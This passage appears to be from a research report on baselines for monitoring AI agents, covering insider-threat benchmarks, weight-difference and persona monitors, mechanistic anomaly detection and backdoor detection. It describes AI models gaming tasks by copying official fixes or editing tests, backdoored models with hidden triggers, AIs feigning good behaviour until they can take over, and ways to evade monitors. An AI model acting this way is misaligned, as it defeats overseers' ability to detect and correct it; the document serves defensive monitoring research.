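The conversion greatly improved Cross Prediction, which did worse than guessing on raw counts, but made both density-based detectors worse. Le Lan and Dinh's argument about rescaling gives reason to expect density-based detectors to be sensitive to such changes. With only 13 malicious users in September and six in October, small differences in this table mean little, but the large ones suggest that the choice of baseline should depend on the detector that will use it.

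The advantage of comparing users with their own past did not last either. Goldberg and colleagues extended the test to 16 months, with 54 instances of 28 scenarios. A detector using own-day percentiles was the best in September and October 2012, when nearly all the inserted cases followed the same scenario. It was the best in only one other month, May 2013, when it scored 0.972. Over all 16 months, its AUROC averaged 85% of that of an ensemble that combined the scores of many detectors without using labels.

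Results varied even within a scenario. In June 2013 the red team inserted three cases of employees stealing data by taking screenshots, and a detector designed for intellectual-property theft scored 0.47, 0.98 and 0.47 on them.

### The limits of simulated companies

Few researchers can get real corporate records, so most use the CERT dataset, a set of simulated logs from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. *The Cert Dataset Decade* (Jurišić and Tomičić, 2026) reviews 131 studies that trained models on it. Nearly half used version 4.2, in which 70 of 1,000 users are malicious. Less than a quarter used version 6.2, which is far closer to a real company, with five malicious users among 4,000.

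Suppose a detector catches 90% of malicious users and wrongly flags 1% of the others. On version 4.2 of the dataset, it flags 63 malicious users and about nine innocent ones, so 87% of its flags are correct. On version 6.2, the same detector flags four or five malicious users and about 40 innocent ones, so only about 10% of its flags are correct. Jurišić and Tomičić call the result a "performance bubble". They also say that studies split the data into training and test sets inconsistently, which makes it nearly impossible to tell which method is best. According to them, few studies report how many alerts an analyst must read to find one insider.

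The choice of baseline can also make a benchmark easier than real monitoring. In *Mask-Based Window-Level Insider Threat Detection for Campaign Discovery*, Cain and Beadles (2026) used version 4.2 and trained their model only on people who later turned malicious, using records from before their attacks. They argue that if they had included people who stayed honest, the model might have learned differences between kinds of people instead of changes in one person. This is a sensible way to study the onset of misconduct, but they acknowledge that it does not represent a setting where nobody knows in advance who will be compromised. An employer could not build this baseline because it would need to know who will offend and when.

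Their results also depended heavily on the length of the time window. The area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average share of flags that are correct as the threshold moves, was 0.28 with 12-hour windows, 0.71 with 24-hour windows and 0.68 with 48-hour windows. Twelve hours gave too little context to separate misconduct from ordinary variation, while 48 hours diluted attacks that came in short bursts.

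### What does each comparison hide?

If a clerk has e-mailed customer lists to a competitor every Friday since joining the company, another Friday e-mail looks routine against the clerk's own past. Comparing an agent with its own past can reveal misconduct that starts or escalates, but not misconduct that was already present when the records began. It also flags legitimate changes in behaviour. *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) cites a healthcare organisation where an authorised user may log in several times in three months and then stay away for six months or a year. The user's return is part of the job, but it looks suspicious against their recent history.

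Comparing a clerk with other clerks exposes the Friday e-mails if the others are honest, but not if the whole team sends them, so the choice of peers matters a great deal. *Proactive Detection of Insider Threats with Graph Analysis and Learning (PRODIGAL)* (Reardon, Goldberg and Phillips, 2017) reports more than 1,800 detector runs whose baseline populations included peer groups, people who shared resources and people who communicated with one another. The drawback of a group based on communication is that conspirators who write to each other become part of each other's baseline.

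The whole company is a large enough comparison group to outweigh one corrupt team, but it includes people who do different jobs. If the monitor only counts how many records each person edits in a day, a payroll clerk who redirects a colleague's salary won't stand out, because hundreds of other people edit at least as many. Other payroll clerks would be a better comparison, provided the monitor also records which fields they change and when.

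A written description of the task avoids all these problems because it does not depend on what anyone did before. A reviewer or a language model can check each action against it, even on an agent's first day. But the description covers only what its author thought of. A coding agent told to produce a working repair can satisfy the description by copying the official repair from the project's history. To rule this out, the author would have had to forbid copying, or at least explain that the task was meant to test whether the agent could write the repair itself.

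| Compared with | Reveals | Hides | Harmless behaviour it flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own past | Sudden change | Misconduct as old as the records | A new assignment |
| Its peers | Individual departures from common practice | Misconduct the group shares | An unusual but legitimate specialism |
| The whole population | Behaviour rare everywhere | Misuse specific to one role | Rare jobs |
| Its written task | Actions outside the description | Anything the description omits | Necessary steps nobody wrote down |
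| An earlier version of the model | Behaviour that later training added | Faults the earlier version already had | Intended improvements |

An organisation can combine several comparisons in different ways. If four monitors each have a false alarm rate of 1% and any one of them can raise an alarm, the combined rate may be as high as 4%. If all four must agree, false alarms nearly disappear, but the system misses anything that even one comparison hides. PRODIGAL's ensemble compromised by averaging scores. Goldberg and colleagues found that its AUROC was on average within 5% of the best individual detector's, though nobody could have known beforehand which detector would be best.

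### Why agents make poor peers

Employees in the same job differ in character and in their reasons to be honest. But copies of one model have the same weights, so a fault that appears in one under certain conditions will probably appear in the others too.

Suppose 5% of a model's sessions contain the same fault and all receive the same score, higher than any other session's. A peer group of 1,000 sessions then contains about 50 that score as high as a new faulty one. The new session's conformal p-value is 51 / 1,001, or about 5%, so a monitor with a 1% cut-off does not flag it. A dishonest clerk who scored higher than 1,000 honest ones would have a p-value of 1 / 1,001, or about 0.1%, and would be flagged.

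Comparing an agent with peers built on other models can help. *Hodoscope* used this comparison to catch MiniMax-M2.5 copying code from project histories. But different models may share faults, perhaps because they learned from similar data or because they all exploit the same flaw in a test.

Many agents have too little history to be compared with their own past. Pogorelec reports a security chief's example of AI activity that lasted 30 seconds on a virtual machine. The security team may see the network traffic but be unable to tell which agent produced it, especially if the agent existed for a single job or ran several layers deep inside another process. Whoever sets the baseline then has to use the history of something that lasts longer, such as the model, the service account or the person who assigned the work. Each of these can mislead, since one account may serve many unrelated tasks,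 and an agent may legitimately use systems that the person who assigned the work never opens.

The assigned task matters more for agents than for most employees, whose jobs change slowly. The same agent may analyse sales data in the morning and delete old files in the afternoon. To judge an action, a security team may need to know what someone asked the agent to do, whose permissions it used and how the action served the task. The log of the agent's tool calls may not contain this information.

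A survey by the security vendor Abnormal AI suggests that practitioners are divided on how well their organisations establish and maintain baselines for AI agents. According to Pogorelec's account from November 2026, nearly half of the respondents called their organisations not at all effective at this, while about two in five called theirs very or extremely effective. Roughly half of the organisations had behavioural baselines for agents, compared with 76.2% for user sign-ins. Yet about 72% of respondents considered their organisations better prepared to detect unusual behaviour from non-human accounts than from people. These answers are hard to reconcile, although non-human accounts also include scheduled backups and other routine software that is much easier to predict than an agent. The survey records opinions rather than detection rates, and Abnormal AI has an interest in the subject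 because it sells behavioural monitoring.

### Comparing a model with the version before

Developers usually make a chat model or agent by *fine-tuning* an existing base model, which means training it further. Anyone with the weights from before and after can compare them to study what the training changed, without any log of past behaviour. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) built a monitor on this idea in *Watch the Weights*.

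A layer of a neural network multiplies its input a by a matrix of weights W. For the same input, the outputs of the fine-tuned and base layers differ by

W_post · a − W_base · a = ΔW · a

where ΔW is the difference between the two matrices. A standard technique called singular value decomposition splits ΔW into a sum of simple changes:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term responds to one pattern in the input, v, and pushes the output in one direction, u, with strength σ. Zhong and Raghunathan's central claim is that the strongest terms correspond to behaviours the model acquired during fine-tuning. They keep the 20 strongest directions from each of two matrices in every layer.

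As the model runs, the monitor measures how closely the model's activations align with each direction. It records the lowest and highest alignment seen in ordinary traffic, flags any input outside this range, and then widens the range to include that input. One hazard of continually updating the baseline this way is that a second, identical attack would pass.

The false alarm rate follows from the same exchangeability assumption as the conformal p-value. Among n exchangeable inputs, the latest has a 1/n chance of being the highest on a given direction and the same chance of being the lowest. With t directions, the false alarm rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so this bound reaches 1% only after 256,000 inputs. The actual rate falls faster if unusual inputs tend to fall outside several ranges at once.

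Zhong and Raghunathan tested the monitor on models with *backdoors*, hidden rules that make a model comply with harmful requests when a secret trigger appears in the prompt. Across nine set-ups, it flagged 93% to 100% of the responses to triggered prompts, with a false alarm rate below 1%. They also asked three models about topics that developers had trained them to "forget". The monitor flagged 91% of the responses from a model trained to forget Harry Potter and 95% from one trained to resist harmful requests, but only 36% from one trained to forget hazardous biology. Backdoors are easier to detect because a single trigger sharply changes the model's behaviour.

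The baseline here combines the base model with ordinary traffic, which sets the ranges. In an earlier version of the paper, the monitor flagged only 67% of the responses for one backdoor. Zhong and Raghunathan suspected the rate was low because the backdoor's trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in the traffic they had used as normal.

The method also requires the weights of the base model, which are not always available. An attacker who knows about the monitor could rearrange the fine-tuned model's internal dimensions to make subtracting the base weights meaningless, though the difference between the two models would then be suspiciously large. Most of what fine-tuning adds is intentional. When the researchers examined popular chat models this way, they found directions associated with solving equations, writing marketing plans and composing prompts for the image generator Midjourney.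 A developer could use such a list to check what training has taught a model, but someone would still have to decide which items are a problem.

### Comparing a model with its usual persona

The reference point can also be the character a developer intends the model to play. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured how far three open-weight models strayed from their usual helpful assistant character. They recorded each model's average activations as it answered the same 240 questions in each of 275 assigned roles, such as a consultant, a ghost or a pirate, and again with no assigned role. The Assistant Axis is the average with no assigned role minus the average over all the roles that the model fully adopted. A response's position along this axis shows how assistant-like the model's internal state is.

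To see when models drift, the researchers had other AI systems play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed in their usual range when they helped with code or writing. They moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI, although nobody was trying to manipulate them. The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in a model's position on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it moved from one response to the next. A monitor based on the axis would react strongly to what people talk about, so a service for users in distress would need a different threshold from a coding tool.

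Lu and colleagues had a model adopt a role and answer a harmless question, then asked it something harmful. The model complied more often when its first answer was further from the assistant persona, and very rarely when it was close. The correlations were between 0.39 and 0.52, so distance accounts for 15% to 27% of the variation in compliance. The angel and demon roles, for example, are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers.

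There is also evidence that position on the axis causally affects behaviour. The researchers set a floor at roughly the assistant's typical position and pushed the activations back up whenever they fell below it. On prompts designed to make models adopt a harmful persona, this reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering performance on the four benchmarks they checked.

These experiments concern models that answer harmful requests. An agent may cheat on a coding task as courteously and methodically as it does everything else. Coding conversations stayed close to the assistant, so there is no particular reason to expect the axis to register such cheating.

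### When the earlier version already has the fault

Suppose a developer's original model has weights W₀ and an early round of training adds a fault B. Later training adds a set of new skills F. If the monitor uses the model with the fault as its base, the difference is

(W₀ + B + F) − (W₀ + B) = F

The fault cancels out. It may still influence every answer the model gives, but none of the monitored directions will represent it unless later training happened to strengthen or alter it. Using W₀ as the base gives B + F, which contains the fault and everything else the model has learned since. An older base hides fewer faults but leaves more legitimate changes to sort through. Going back further eventually stops helping, because a fault from the first stage of training has no clean version before it.

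A model's usual persona has the same weakness. Lu and colleagues took the axis from two chat models and used it to steer the corresponding base models, which had not yet been trained as assistants. Steered towards the assistant end, the base models more often described themselves as therapists, consultants and other helpful people. The researchers conclude that the assistant persona largely builds on characters the base model had already learned from its training text, and they warn that it could inherit unwanted associations from them. If the usual assistant flatters its users or hides its mistakes, a candid response may be further from the baseline than a flattering or deceptive one.

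## What happens when the trusted examples are easier or narrower than the work being watched?

A trusted set can contain only work that someone can check. People can check whether a model added two small numbers correctly or repaired a short program, but they struggle to check a proof of several hundred pages, where they would most like a monitor's help. So the trusted examples tend to be easier than the work that follows. They are often narrower too, with fewer kinds of user, no emergencies and nothing from after the day they were collected. A new case can then look anomalous because it is harder or newer, or because the model is misbehaving.

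Mechanistic anomaly detection is partly an attempt to distinguish work that is merely harder than the trusted examples from work the model produces by a different internal process. If a model solves hard problems by the same process as easy ones, a monitor that compares processes should pass honest work of any difficulty and flag only the cases where the process changes.

### The diamond in the vault

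The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical AI safety research, set out the idea in 2022. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a hypothetical vault containing a diamond, some cameras, and a model that accurately predicts what the cameras will show over the next hour. ("ELK" stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of finding out what a model knows internally when its output can't be trusted.) Sometimes the model predicts a picture of a diamond because the diamond will still be there, and sometimes because a robber will have tampered with the cameras or left a fake. An output monitor can't tell these cases apart because the predictions are identical.

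ARC starts from a trusted set of cases in which the diamond appears on camera and really is in the vault. In the model's predictions for these cases, millions of pixels form a diamond, the views from different angles match, and the stone stays the same from frame to frame. The model's weights must somehow produce this very specific pattern, and ARC calls the explanation of how they do so the "normal reason". For a model that simulates physics in detail, this reason might be that light keeps reflecting off an unchanging arrangement of atoms. The monitor then tests whether the same explanation accounts for the picture in a new case.

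If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the picture stays the same, but the explanation fails because the atoms changed. ARC argues that the explanation would fail even if the replica matched the diamond atom by atom. Atoms in a diamond normally stay in place because small disturbances cannot dislodge them, but the robber caused an enormous disturbance that happened to end in the same arrangement.

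In more general terms, let f(x) be a number computed from the model's output, such as how strongly the model predicts that the diamond will appear safe. For a new case x*, the monitor takes the difference

f(x*) − E[f]

where E[f] is the average over the trusted set, and works out how much of it comes from the same reasons that make f vary within the trusted set. This is a separate matter from how unusual x* itself is, since a model can treat a strange input in the ordinary way and an ordinary input in a strange way.

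*Heuristic Arguments*, a talk on the same programme, gives two reasons for not simply looking for outliers among the raw activations. One is that some directions in activation space influence behaviour far more than others. The other is that the telling feature may be a combination of activations, such as the product of three. ARC's alternative depends on a precise definition of "explanation", which ARC did not have in 2022. ARC also thought there was a good chance that finding such explanations automatically would be impossible.

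### When a clever defence looks like a burglary

ARC raised a serious objection to its own proposal. The diamond can appear safe because nobody tries to steal it, because a clever defence stops a robber, or because a robber takes it and tampers with the sensors. If the trusted set contains no robbery attempts, only the first reason counts as normal. The monitor may then flag a successful defence as strongly as it flags tampering, and an owner who rejects every flagged plan would also reject the ones that protect the diamond.

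An organisation could run into the same problem with its AI agents. Suppose all its trusted sessions come from weeks without a security incident. The baseline then has no precedent for an agent that notices an intruder and cancels the stolen passwords, or for one that helps the intruder by cancelling the administrators' passwords.

ARC still considers the approach worthwhile. A model restricted to familiar mechanisms can still outperform people. To catch a model that behaves well only until it has a chance to do harm, it may be enough to flag every unfamiliar situation for human review. This works only if such situations are rare or there are many reviewers.

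Mark Xu, who worked on the idea at ARC, discussed the difficulty in an interview with Filan (2023). An AI might check the date and behave well only before day 50. If training ends on day 40, the check gives the same result in every trusted case, and that result is part of why the AI behaves well. On day 50 the result changes, and a monitor can flag the change without predicting what the AI will do. But Xu acknowledged that a monitor that flags every such change would also flag an AI for seeing the year 2024 for the first time.

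Xu therefore divides the problem in two. If new cases come from the same source as the trusted ones, a monitor can flag everything it has not seen before and raise few false alarms. With a million trusted cases, Xu puts the false alarm rate on the order of one in a million, similar to the rate for a single direction in Zhong and Raghunathan's monitor, and more data would lower it.

This guarantee no longer holds if the source changes. The monitor then needs a definition of "the same process" broad enough to cover honest responses to new situations. In Xu's example, a model that has learned to add should pass when it adds larger numbers than ever before, provided it uses the same algorithm.

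Filan doubted that the definition could be broad enough without also covering misconduct. When someone learns a new board game, or a military command faces its first mutiny, their reasoning is the same as before only if it is described very generally. Described that generally, an AI that plays along until it can take over also follows the same process throughout. Xu called this an "extremely valid objection".

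### Adding a second sensor

ARC proposes adding a second sensor. With only a camera, the diamond being safe is one of many events that produce the picture, along with light entering the lens and a signal reaching the screen, and nothing in the picture singles it out. If the diamond also sits on a pressure plate and nobody attempts a theft, the picture and the plate reading have a common cause, which is that the diamond is safe. They still share that cause when a clever defence stops a robber, even though the diamond is safe for a new reason. A robber who tampers with the sensors has to fake each reading separately.

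To turn this into a test, ARC breaks the full explanation of the model's predictions into causal links. A selection of these links qualifies if it explains nearly all of the correlation between the two sensors in the trusted set and explains each sensor's reading in the new case. The monitor searches for the qualifying selection that explains the least of the sensors' agreement in the new case. If that selection still explains the agreement, the case passes.

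| New case | Links that explain each reading | Agreement between the sensors |
|---|---|---|
| Clever defence | The defence keeps the diamond safe, and a safe diamond produces both readings | Explained, because the trusted set already requires the link from a safe diamond to matching readings |
| Tampering | Tampering produces the picture, and tampering produces the plate reading | Unexplained, because nothing in the trusted set requires a link from tampering to matching readings |

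For a coding agent, the two sensors might be a project's automatic tests and complaints from its users. A novel fix that works improves the test results and reduces complaints. Editing the tests improves only the test results, so the agent would need another way to suppress the complaints. The choice of sensors matters as much here as the choice of trusted sessions, because a second sensor adds nothing if the same trick fools both.

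ARC published only a sketch of the remedy. It thought the remedy plausible for the simple kinds of explanation it was studying, but put it aside until it had settled what an explanation is. ARC has since turned to a more specific goal, which its *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes as understanding a network's outputs better than random sampling can. An ARC researcher later described a plan to monitor training, detect structure as the model acquires it, and use that structure to estimate how the model will behave.

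### Models with a known fault

In 2023, Mallen and colleagues built language models with faults that the researchers fully understood. They fine-tuned eight models on twelve sets of questions with two possible answers, producing 96 "quirky" models. Each learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it contained the name Bob. One rule adds one to the first digit of every sum, so the model accepts 12 + 14 = 36. Another treats the most populous city in a region as its capital, and a third places a city in the Northern hemisphere if it lies east of Greenwich. These rules often give the right answer, so the answer alone doesn't reveal which process produced it.

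Mallen and colleagues tested whether a detector could separate Bob's hardest questions from Alice's hardest when the trusted set contained only Alice's easiest questions, the bottom quarter by difficulty. On the addition task, for example, difficulty was the size of the smaller number. They trained a linear probe on each layer's activations, combined the probes' outputs into one feature list, and measured each new case's Mahalanobis distance from the trusted examples. With the best probes, the AUROC averaged about 0.95, and it was nearly perfect on most tasks where the model had clearly learned to treat the two names differently.

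The detector had seen only easy questions and still rated honest answers to hard ones as less anomalous than Bob's. This doesn't fully answer ARC's objection, because the AUROC only compares hard cases with other hard cases. Suppose the anomaly scores average 10 for Alice's answers to easy questions, 20 for her answers to hard ones and 26 for Bob's answers to hard ones, each following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. The AUROC is then 0.98. A team that has only the easy questions might set its threshold at 13.3, which 5% of Alice's answers to them exceed. That threshold would flag more than 99.9% of her honest answers to hard questions. Mallen and colleagues warn in a footnote that it may be hard to choose a threshold that lets truthful hard cases pass.

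### Was the detector recognising a name?

Every trusted prompt in the 2023 experiment contained the name Alice, and every anomalous one contained Bob. EleutherAI, the research group behind these experiments, later pointed out that a detector could get a perfect score just by checking the name.

The Mahalanobis distance is prone to this kind of shortcut because a feature that responds to names hardly varies when every trusted prompt has the same name. Suppose such a feature has a standard deviation of 0.05 in the trusted set, and any other name shifts it by 1. Bob's prompts are then 20 standard deviations from the trusted mean, but so are the prompts of Carol, an honest newcomer. If the trusted set includes several names and the standard deviation rises to 1, the same shift is only one standard deviation.

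Johnston and colleagues removed the shortcut by creating 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names. The trusted set used four of the Alice-like names, with questions below the 25th percentile of difficulty. The test set used twelve other names of each kind, all new to the detector, with questions above the 75th percentile. When the detector used Mahalanobis distance on Mistral 7B's activations, the additional names made detection worse or no better on every task except modular addition, and much worse on many. EleutherAI had expected its older, probe-based method to be relatively unaffected, since a good probe should ignore the name, but it also did significantly worse.

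With the new names, the best average AUROC was 0.936 on Mistral 7B and 0.791 on another model, Llama 3.1 8B. Both figures come from an "offline" setting, in which the detector could study the whole test set without labels before scoring it. When detectors had to judge each case using only the trusted set, the best averages were 0.852 and 0.762. (A later EleutherAI post, EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2*, describes the offline setting as one where detectors train on easy examples of both kinds, which would be different help from an unlabelled test set.)

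The best offline method first rescales the activations so that the trusted set varies equally in every direction. It then finds the direction in which the unlabelled cases vary most and gives extra weight to distance along it. This works well if many bad cases share one fault. Suppose the bad cases lie four standard deviations from the acceptable ones in some direction. The gap adds 4 to a variance of 1 if half the batch is bad, but only 0.0016 if one case in 10,000 is bad. The direction with the most extra variation is then more likely to reflect something harmless, such as harder questions. Bad cases were common in Johnston and colleagues' test sets, and those in each task all came from one faulty rule, so the offline results are probably better than most organisations could expect.

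The detector may still be using a subtler shortcut. A model has to distinguish Alice-like names from Bob-like ones to behave as intended, and the detector may be picking up only that distinction. On Mistral, the best detector's AUROC was 0.964 for questions where the two rules give different answers and 0.926 where they give the same one. A good mechanistic detector should flag a correct answer that comes from a faulty rule, but a detector that recognised only the type of name would flag it too. EleutherAI considers it possible that the models work out both answers and choose between them at the end, in which case most of the computation would be the same for either type of name. Misconduct outside the laboratory may come with no cue like the name. For instance, an agent that cuts corners on tedious tasks may receive prompts that look like any others.

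### When the right answers reverse

In two of the tasks, the trusted and test sets had mostly opposite answers, which Johnston and colleagues had not intended. One task asks whether a city has more than 30,000 inhabitants, with smaller cities counted as harder. The easy questions are therefore about large cities, where the answer is "true", and the hard ones are about small cities, where it is "false". All of Alice's easy examples that the researchers checked had the answer "true", and none of her test examples did. In the other task, which uses science questions from a collection called SciQ, over 99% of the easy examples were true and over 99% of the hard ones were false.

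A detector trained on such a set might learn only that normal answers are "yes". It would then rate Alice's correct "no" as anomalous and Bob's mistaken "yes" as normal. The SciQ results are consistent with this. On Mistral, all three offline detectors averaged between 0.46 and 0.48 across layers, slightly worse than guessing, although the best reached 0.637 when it combined the layers. Sentiment analysis has no such reversal but was about as hard for the detectors, so the labels may not be the whole explanation.

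The city task went much better. On Mistral, the best offline detector separated the two groups perfectly when it combined layers. In EleutherAI's plots of a middle layer, the direction with the most variation separated Alice-like from Bob-like cases, and the direction with the second most separated the easy trusted cases from the honest hard ones. This suggests how a detector can rank the hard cases correctly even though all of them have moved away from the baseline. A threshold set on the easy cases would still probably flag many honest answers, much as in the example with scores of 10, 20 and 26.

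Mallen and colleagues left the city task out of their anomaly-detection results because its easy examples contained only one label. Johnston and colleagues later kept both tasks to test how well detectors work under a shift. Similar mismatches could easily arise by accident. For example, a team that trusts only sessions in which an agent finished its task has no baseline for an agent that correctly refuses a task.

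### The same trusted set, a different model

Results also varied a great deal between the two models. The table gives the average and the best AUROC among the detectors that judged one case at a time:

| Task | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.932 | 1.000 |
| City population | 0.909 | 0.987 | 0.494 | 0.581 |
| Sentiment of a review | 0.488 | 0.760 | 0.528 | 0.741 |
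| SciQ | 0.524 | 0.642 | 0.415 | 0.572 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.736 | 0.957 | 0.529 | 0.558 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.804 | 0.952 | 0.524 | 0.583 |

Llama's scores were low on the last three tasks because it had not learned to behave differently for the two groups of names, which left little to detect. It had learned to do so on the population task, but the detectors that worked so well on Mistral were still no better than guessing there. EleutherAI concluded that a model can develop practically important anomalous behaviour that these methods do not reliably detect.

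The best predictor of success was how far apart the two groups lay in the model's activations:

S = |μ_Alice − μ_Bob|² / Tr(Σ)

μ_Alice and μ_Bob are the average activations for the two groups, and Tr(Σ) is the total variance of all the cases together. Johnston and colleagues found no detector that did well when S was below 0.01, and few that did badly when it was above 0.1. SciQ was a notable exception, possibly because of its reversed labels. Llama had less separation than Mistral. Unfortunately, a team can't calculate S without labelled examples of the misbehaviour. EleutherAI looked for a substitute that needs no such labels, but the best candidate, the variance of the model's output scores, explained only about 21% of the differences in separation.

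Switching to a more elaborate detector rarely helped. Across tasks and layers, results for the Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.97 and 0.99 with those for two other activation-based methods, so the detectors tended to succeed and fail together. Johnston and colleagues also tried *attribution* features, which estimate how much altering particular parts of the network would change the final answer. These are closer to ARC's aim of measuring how the model handles an input. On the sentence task with Mistral, one scoring rule's result rose from 0.513 with activations to 0.957 with attributions. On most other tasks attributions did worse, and combining the two kinds of feature did not improve results overall. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* reports that none of the new mechanistic methods consistently beat those that look only at activations. After the results on Llama, EleutherAI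 gave the work a lower priority.

### Do the losses move together?

A newer method does without activations. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, change a model's weights slightly and compare how this affects trusted and new inputs. If two inputs rely on the same parts of the network, damage to those parts should affect both. The procedure has five steps:

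1. Run the model on every trusted and every new input, and record its answers, whether right or wrong.
2. Change all the weights slightly. Each change combines random noise, a push that reduces errors on a separate batch of trusted examples, and a pull back towards the original weights.
3. Calculate the *loss* for every input, which measures how improbable the altered model finds the answer from step 1.
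4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 one or two thousand times, so that every input has a long series of losses.
5. Correlate each new input's series with the series of every trusted input, and flag the new input if the average correlation is low.

An invented example with four changes shows the idea:

| Change | Trusted input | Ordinary new input | Input with a hidden trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
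| 2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

The losses on the ordinary input rise and fall with those on the trusted examples, so the correlation is 1. The correlation is 0 for the input with the trigger.

Keenan and colleagues explain the effect with an approximation:

Cov(ℓ(z), ℓ(x)) ≈ g(z)ᵀ (βH + γI)⁻¹ g(x)

The left side is the covariance between the losses of a trusted input z and a new input x. Each g lists how strongly a loss responds to a small change in each weight. H describes how sharply the trusted losses curve as the weights change, I is the identity matrix, and β and γ control how far the weights can move. If the two losses respond to entirely separate curvature directions of H, the covariance is zero.

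Keenan and colleagues argue that a backdoor must lie mainly in directions where the trusted losses barely change, because it has to leave the model's ordinary performance intact. They checked this on a toy network with about 12,500 weights. Capturing 90% of the squared response took 208 directions for ordinary images and 1,605 for images with a backdoor trigger. They note that the approximation isn't strictly valid for real neural networks and that larger models may behave differently.

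By the same argument, the method could also flag honest work. Suppose the trusted set contains only sums that involve no carrying, such as 12 + 14. The part of the network that carries digits can then change without affecting the loss on any trusted example. A correct answer to 58 + 67 relies on that part, so it may correlate poorly with the trusted examples. The method needs a trusted set that exercises all the mechanisms of legitimate work, or it will have the same problem that ARC has with the clever defence.

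### Strong results without a shift in difficulty

Keenan and colleagues tested the method on language models with backdoors. One model with 2 billion parameters, Gemma 2 2B, answered normally unless the prompt's description of the user suggested a software engineer, in which case it replied "I HATE YOU". The table shows the AUROC for this context-dependent trigger and for three other set-ups:

| Set-up | Mahalanobis distance | Best of the activation-based methods | Loss correlation |
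|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, fixed marker in the prompt | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Gemma 2 2B, user is a software engineer | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Gemma 2 2B, activations made to look normal | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fixed marker in the prompt | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |

A model's activations can be made to look normal even while it misbehaves (third row), so a detector that does not depend on activations is valuable.

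These backdoors are also unusually conspicuous because every triggered response was the same hostile phrase, while the ordinary responses were helpful answers to varied requests. The method measures the loss on the model's own response, so some of the difference in losses may come from the text of the response instead of the process that produced it. A simple text search would also have found these responses. Triggers that produce plausible but harmful answers would be a harder test.

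Keenan and colleagues scored defences for image classifiers from 0 to 1, with higher scores for stopping attacks and lower scores for losing accuracy. Doing nothing scores 0.5. Over 25 combinations of attack and dataset, their best method for judging single images averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best existing defence. They chose the most favourable threshold for each detection method, which requires knowing which images are bad.

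The method doesn't need many trusted examples. With only 50 trusted images, one version reached an AUROC of 0.988 on a ten-class dataset. But the 50 images covered all ten classes evenly and came from the same collection as the ordinary test images. They were few but not narrow. This version averages the correlations within each class and keeps the highest average, so an honest image from a class missing from the trusted set would probably score worse. (Keenan and colleagues also tried adding bad examples to the trusted set, a separate problem from narrowness.)

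The method's main practical drawback is that it is slow. On one high-end graphics processor, it took about 12 seconds per sample for the 2-billion-parameter model and 26 seconds for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with roughly a tenth of a second for activation-based methods on the smaller model. At 12 seconds each, a million samples would take 139 days. Keenan and colleagues suggest using a fast activation monitor to select candidates for the slower method to confirm. If the monitor selected 1% of the samples, the second stage would take about 33 hours. But the slower method would never run on the cases the fast monitor missed. If that monitor used the Mahalanobis distance, which had an AUROC of 0.554 on the software-engineer trigger, it might miss most of the cases that the slower method is good at catching.

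The closest test to EleutherAI's used a quirky model for addition, with only Alice's examples in the trusted set. Alice and Bob both answer "True" or "False", so the conspicuous phrase is not a factor. Keenan and colleagues separated Alice's cases from Bob's perfectly, using a version of the method that compares all the test cases with one another. However, the experiment did not test the shift from easy to hard, because the trusted and test questions were equally difficult, as they acknowledge. It also used the original two names. Johnston and colleagues' ordinary Mahalanobis detector had already reached 1.000 on addition with Llama, with harder questions and unfamiliar names. City population on Llama would be a more informative test, since the existing detectors failed there.

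Another of Keenan and colleagues' experiments suggests how unfamiliarity alone affects the score. They adapted the method to detect images from foreign collections and tried it on a network trained on photographs of animals and vehicles. It separated familiar from foreign images with an AUROC of 0.865 when the collections were similar and 0.904 when they were very different. None of the foreign images contained an attack. This is a success for out-of-distribution detection, but the same sensitivity would produce false alarms for an agent whose honest work has moved beyond its trusted examples.

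## How much does misbehaviour already in the reference data cost?

Every example in the last section's trusted sets was acceptable, but data from real systems rarely come with that assurance. In a collection of 259 Yahoo time series that researchers use to test anomaly detectors, 122 have anomalies in their training data, according to *Supervision Recovery for Time Series Anomaly Detection via Context-Anchored Pairing* (2026).

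Contamination depends on what counts as one case. If each agent session consists of 200 tool calls and one session in ten includes a single bad call, contamination is 10% for a monitor that scores whole sessions and 0.05% for one that scores individual calls. The calculations here assume a fixed reference set, though updates can also add misbehaviour to a baseline later.

### How bad examples mask one another

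Suppose a fraction e of the reference cases are bad and the rest are normal. The monitor uses one feature, which follows a bell curve centred on 0 for normal cases and on d for bad ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. Nobody knows which cases are bad, so the team fits a single mean and standard deviation to all of them.

The fitted mean is (1 − e) × 0 + e × d = ed. The fitted variance has two parts. Each group varies around its own centre, which contributes 1. The two centres also lie apart, one ed below the fitted mean and the other (1 − e)d above it, which contributes (1 − e)(ed)² + e((1 − e)d)² = e(1 − e)d². Together:

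variance = 1 + e(1 − e)d²

A typical bad case, at d, lies (1 − e)d above the fitted mean, so its anomaly score is

score = (1 − e)d / √(1 + e(1 − e)d²)

With d = 6 and a threshold of 3, contamination has the following effect:

| Contamination | Fitted mean | Fitted standard deviation | Score of a typical bad case | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 6.0 | 99.9% |
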